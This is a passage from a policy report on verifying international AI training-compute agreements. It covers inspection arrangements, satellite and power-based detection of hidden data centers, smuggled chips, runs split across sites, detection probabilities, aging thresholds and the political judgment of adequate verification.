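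In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the best predictor of who inspects is whether an agreement has two parties or many. They also found that international institutions play a disproportionate role in inspections between adversaries. They recommend starting with government oversight of laboratories under bilateral agreements, while building an international institution for later. The paper came from an online research sprint, so it is more useful as a survey of options than as strong evidence for any one of them.

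Dividing the work looks most promising. Experts from both countries would examine the equipment before installation. A joint technical staff, like the secretariat in Daley's example, would operate it and keep the records sealed. Each government would receive the same results and decide for itself whether the other had cheated. Neither government could veto the other's conclusion, and the arrangement would keep the raw data from both intelligence services as far as possible.

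The joint staff would still need a rule for opening an investigation. Another Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysis suggests that unusual compute use should automatically trigger inspections, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. Automatic triggers could also limit spying, since neither government could invent a suspicion to get into a site that interested it. A badly set trigger would instead open compliant sites to inspectors whenever a meter malfunctioned.

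### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers have measured how well several kinds of equipment detect cheating, but they know much less about what a hostile analyst could learn from the same equipment. In an experiment to measure both, a company would carry out a series of training runs, some secretly above an agreed threshold. One team would try to detect the violations. A second team would receive exactly what the inspector receives, along with public information, and try to work out the number of chips, the schedule, the size of the model and the training method.

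The researchers would repeat this with different amounts of monitoring data. Harack's side would have strong evidence if some level of access revealed nearly all serious violations while the second team did little better than it could with public information alone. Daley's doubts would look justified if every level that revealed the violations also revealed the cluster's size or the company's methods. The result might well differ by secret, with model weights easier to protect than cluster sizes.

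Daley wants such tests to use threat models agreed in advance, disclose their funding and be independently replicated. A panel that both governments trust could handle the sensitive parts and publish only its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. Each government would probably also want its own intelligence service to attack the equipment. Those services might not reveal everything they found, because they could use an unfixed flaw to read a rival's data.

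## Whether a hidden training run would be found in time

Power meters and sealed boxes can only check data centers that inspectors know about. A government that wanted to break the example rule would probably train in a secret cluster, or divide the work so that no single site looked large enough to matter. Daley treats these as different problems. Inspectors have to detect a secret cluster, but if a run is divided among several firms or countries, they have to recognize the pieces as one run and work out who is responsible. Both kinds of cheating are easier if the national chip count is wrong.

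*How to Catch a GPU* compares searching for hidden sites with tracking new chips and monitoring data centers that governments already know about. It concludes that as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites would be the first of the three to fail. Yet the eight proposals it reviews focus mostly on known data centers.

### Fast runs and slow runs

Colossus, a data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI, drew about 300 megawatts (MW) in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). It held about 200,000 AI chips, so each chip accounted for about 1.5 kilowatts. The table applies that figure to the example rule.

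| Chips | Power | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | about 29 |
| 29,000 | about 43 MW | about 100 |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | about 290 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | about 2,900 |

The run in every row uses the same total electricity, about 104 gigawatt-hours, or roughly what 10,000 American homes use in a year. A slower run only lowers the power the site draws at any one time, and a satellite or a power company is more likely to notice a high power draw than a high total.

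A site drawing 150 MW needs a large power connection and a lot of cooling equipment. A 1.5 MW site could pass for an ordinary commercial building, but its run would take nearly eight years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end. The hard cases are sites of 15 to 45 MW, where a government with 10,000 to 30,000 chips could finish in three to ten months.

### Searching for undeclared sites

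Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, catalogs large data centers from public sources. It often starts with a permit, a company document or a news report, then buys satellite images of the area. After its researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognized the company's style of building. They use the cooling equipment, which sits around the building or on its roof, to help estimate how much power the site uses, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

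*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch's catalog covers sites holding about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The share is low partly because Epoch looked only for large sites. Many sites under 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power without appearing in the catalog.

A secret project would be harder to find, since nobody would publish its permits. Satellite images may be more useful for checking what a government or company has announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found cases where the images contradicted the announced construction schedule.

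Software can search satellite images for data centers without a prior lead. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested one such program. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the program found every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size.

Cooling equipment probably explains the difference. A 10 MW site usually has cooling towers or large water chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building looks odd. A 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW one fits inside a 12-meter container.

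At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 10 MW supplies about 6,700 chips, which would take 14 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. If Clymer's result holds generally, satellites could spot any undisguised site with enough chips to break the example rule within a year. However, that result rests on one analysis with only four small sites. Public research also cannot rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be better than public researchers at finding such sites.

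Electricity records could help because AI data centers draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average, so a steady 15 MW load would be weak evidence of an AI data center. Inspectors would also have to rely on records from the host country's power companies, and a cheating government could falsify them. Aircraft could take sharper pictures than satellites, but the host can close its airspace.

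Purchases, employees and intelligence might reveal a hidden training run, but no comparable test has measured how often they would. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence "unclear." Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

The history of nuclear arms control gives some reason to hope that a hidden training run would be found in time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the strongest verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty and New START, have had no known major failures, while earlier, weaker systems missed some major violations. However, the stronger systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and any violation that nobody detected would be missing from the record.

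### Chips missing from the count

Inspectors could avoid much of this search if they knew where every chip was. If governments tracked all new chips from the day an agreement began, inspectors would only have to find the ones made before then.

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these with more work, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A government would need only 29,000 of those to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

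Smuggling is one reason the Chinese count is so uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures measure computing power, so one newer chip counts as more than one H100.

Epoch made the estimate in two ways. The first started with indictments and news reports of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, which added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusted this total for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling is mostly guesswork. Epoch assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had found between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggled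 chips, with a median of 25 percent. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

In the other calculation, Epoch multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The result was about 700,000 chips, with an even wider range because both the number of sellers and their sales are uncertain.

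Other estimates are lower but overlap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s was smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figures and Epoch used parts of the same model, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

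Trade records reveal only a small part of the traffic in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy some 400 H100s.

Epoch's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is 45 times what a 100-day run needs. American officials therefore could not use their own records to tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete. The Chinese government could probably find many of the smuggled chips, since selling them is legal in China, but the United States would have to trust it to declare them all.

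China's own factories add chips that never appear in foreign sales records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that new American rules would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026, which puts Chinese production below 500,000. If China made 400,000 and inspectors missed a tenth of them, a training run on those 40,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in 72 days.

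The H200s would be easier to count, because the rules require every chip to pass through an American testing laboratory before it goes to China. But Chinese companies have ordered few of them, which Bessent blamed on China's efforts to develop competing chips, according to Mint. If China relies more on its own chips, American sales records will cover a smaller share of its supply, and inspectors will need more access to Chinese factories.

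McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's chips are falling further behind Nvidia's in performance. If he is right, a secret training run on Huawei chips would need more chips, and probably more electricity, than the same run on Nvidia's, which would make it somewhat easier for inspectors to detect.

A government could also set chips aside before an agreement began. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered this for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a verified deal. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year early, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent (80 percent range) of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

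Today 1.5 million chips would be about 7 percent of the world's frontier chips, so the estimate must be for a future with far more computing power. The group's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

Rodriguez and Cox are more reassuring in their summary of *Plan A*. They report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. But 1 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, seven times what the 100-day run requires.

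### Runs divided among several sites

A developer could also divide a 96-day run among six sites of 5,000 chips each, if the links between them did not slow the work much. Each site would draw 7.5 MW, below the size at which Clymer's program worked.

Companies have legitimate reasons to learn how to split a training run across several sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. No existing industrial site uses that much power, so companies may spread training over several sites. If they do, a run across several sites will no longer look suspicious, and anyone who wants to hide a run will have better methods for splitting it up.

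Dividing a secret training run among several sites has drawbacks, because every extra site needs power, equipment and staff, and evidence from one may lead inspectors to the others. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding each of six sites independently, they have a 74 percent chance of finding at least one. With a 10 percent chance for each site, that falls to 47 percent. A government would therefore gain from dividing the run only if small sites were much harder to find than one large site.

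MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several methods together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. MIRI was defending its own proposed agreement, which limits unmonitored chips much more strictly than the example rule does. Under the example rule, clusters of 5,000 chips would be common and legal, so finding one would not show that anybody had cheated.

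If all six sites were on the declared list, the government would be hiding only the connection between them. The records at each site would show a permitted run of about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors who sampled the work at one site might find nothing wrong. To detect the connection, they would have to compare records across sites and look for runs that contributed to the same model.

### Detection before the run ends

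Evidence of a secret site may arrive gradually. An analyst might notice an unexplained power line one month and a large order of cooling equipment a few months later. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of detecting the site each month, and the months are independent, then:

chance of detection within n months = 1 − 0.8^n

After a year this comes to about 93 percent, so even weak monitoring can eventually become quite reliable.

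The chances of detection in different months may not be independent, though. Suppose that half of all hidden sites are so well disguised that inspectors will never find them, and that inspectors have a 40 percent chance each month of finding any of the others. The chance of finding a site in the first month is still 20 percent, but the chance of finding it within a year is only about 50 percent. Another year would add almost nothing, because inspectors would already have found nearly all the sites they could find. Several detection methods can also fail for the same reason. For example, a government that controls the power companies and the press could suppress evidence from both.

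Many runs also take less than a year. If inspectors had a steady 20 percent chance of detecting a run each month, they would have about a 52 percent chance of detecting a 100-day run before it ended, and a 19 percent chance for a 29-day run. They would have more time if they could spot the site under construction. If building and equipping it took nine months, and the monthly chance were the same throughout, they would have an 89 percent chance of detecting even the 29-day project before the run ended.

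Suppose governments then need 40 days to check the evidence, get inspectors into the site and have the host stop the work. A 100-day run would have to be detected in its first 60 days, and the chance of that is about 36 percent. Forty days may be optimistic, since the American procedure for checking Chinese buyers allows up to 120 days of delay before the strictest penalties begin.

Detecting a hidden training run after the model is finished is too late to serve as a warning, and no inspector could confirm that every copy of the weights had been deleted. Stopping the run near the end may not help much either, because developers save copies as they train, and a model that is 90 percent trained may be almost as useful as a finished one. A late discovery can still lead to punishment, which might deter the next attempt.

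### How a threshold ages

If training efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with a third of that compute next year and a ninth the year after. The run would fall below the threshold, so the developer would not have to declare it.

It would also be harder to detect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the computing power AI systems get from each watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.34 a year. The table combines this growth with the illustrative tripling of training efficiency for a 100-day run.

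| Years from now | Compute for the same result | Power with today's chips | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 43 MW | 43 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 14 MW | 11 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.8 MW | 2.7 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 MW | 0.7 MW |

Within two years, the site would fall below the 10 MW at which Clymer's program was reliable. If training efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead, this would take two to four years, depending on the chips. A government could keep lowering the legal threshold, but that would not make small sites easier to find.

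A developer can also improve a model's results without another large training run. Reasoning models use extra compute during inference to work through a problem before they answer. Daley warns that this can add capabilities that a rule about training would miss. A company could train a model just below 10^26 FLOP, then give it far more compute for each question.

Some proposals try to cover part of this gap. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, MIRI's draft agreement has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. Two other proposals limit how many operations per second a system may perform, which could restrict inference as well as training. But millions of customers use inference every day, so limiting it would affect ordinary business much more than the example rule would.

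Daley still thinks training compute is worth monitoring for now, but only as a warning indicator that governments would have to revise or replace as the technology changed.

### How much certainty is enough

No combination of these methods would find every hidden run, so each government would have to decide how much risk of undetected cheating it could accept. Verification is adequate when a government judges the remaining risk tolerable. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that this judgment is political. Scientists can measure what an instrument detects, how often it gives false alarms and what it would cost to evade it. Those measurements rule out some claims, but they cannot determine how much risk a government should take.

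In the dispute over nuclear tests muffled by underground cavities, opponents of a test ban treated any chance of successful cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to find suitable rock and contain the explosion, and what would happen to a government that got caught. Both sides used real science, but neither side derived its standard for how much risk to accept from that science.

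A debate about AI could go the same way. An opponent of the example rule could truthfully say that satellites may miss a site with 1,000 chips. A supporter could reply that the site would need nearly eight years to reach the threshold, and the opponent could answer that ten such sites together would need only 290 days. Daley expects some objections to expose real faults and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements."

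How much risk a government can tolerate also depends on what its rival could gain by cheating. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would probably need more than three years to perform as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, and the declared projects would keep advancing during that time. Failing to detect the cluster might therefore be tolerable under the example rule, though not under a halt.

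Negotiators would have to settle at least five things before they could call verification adequate:

- The size of violation that matters. The strict limits in the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* reviews range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand.
- The chance and speed of detection. An 80 percent chance of detecting a run within two months would require about a 55 percent chance each month, far above the 20 percent in the earlier example.
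- The number of false alarms. If a country had 300 large data centers and each had a 1 percent chance of causing a false alarm in a given month, inspectors would have 36 false leads a year. The INF Treaty never allowed more than 20 short-notice inspections a year.
- The revision of thresholds. The governments could set a schedule in advance or let a technical body propose changes, but they would have to decide what happens if one of them objects.
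- The consequences of a violation, including what evidence would justify them.

How to respond proportionately to evidence of a violation has received little attention, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* leaves the question to future research. Daley wants graduated consequences. For example, a missing record might lead to more questions, while a confirmed secret run would bring heavier penalties.

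A host that refuses an inspection is a harder case. Baker and colleagues note that governments could presume that a refusal signals a violation, as they can in nuclear nonproliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a breach of procedure. Without such a rule, a cheating government would do better to refuse than to let inspectors find the evidence. But a government protecting an unrelated military secret might refuse too, and the other side could not directly tell the difference. Treating refusal as a breach of procedure seems more workable, because the other side could impose a moderate penalty, such as withholding its own declarations until inspectors got in, without proving that a secret run had taken place.
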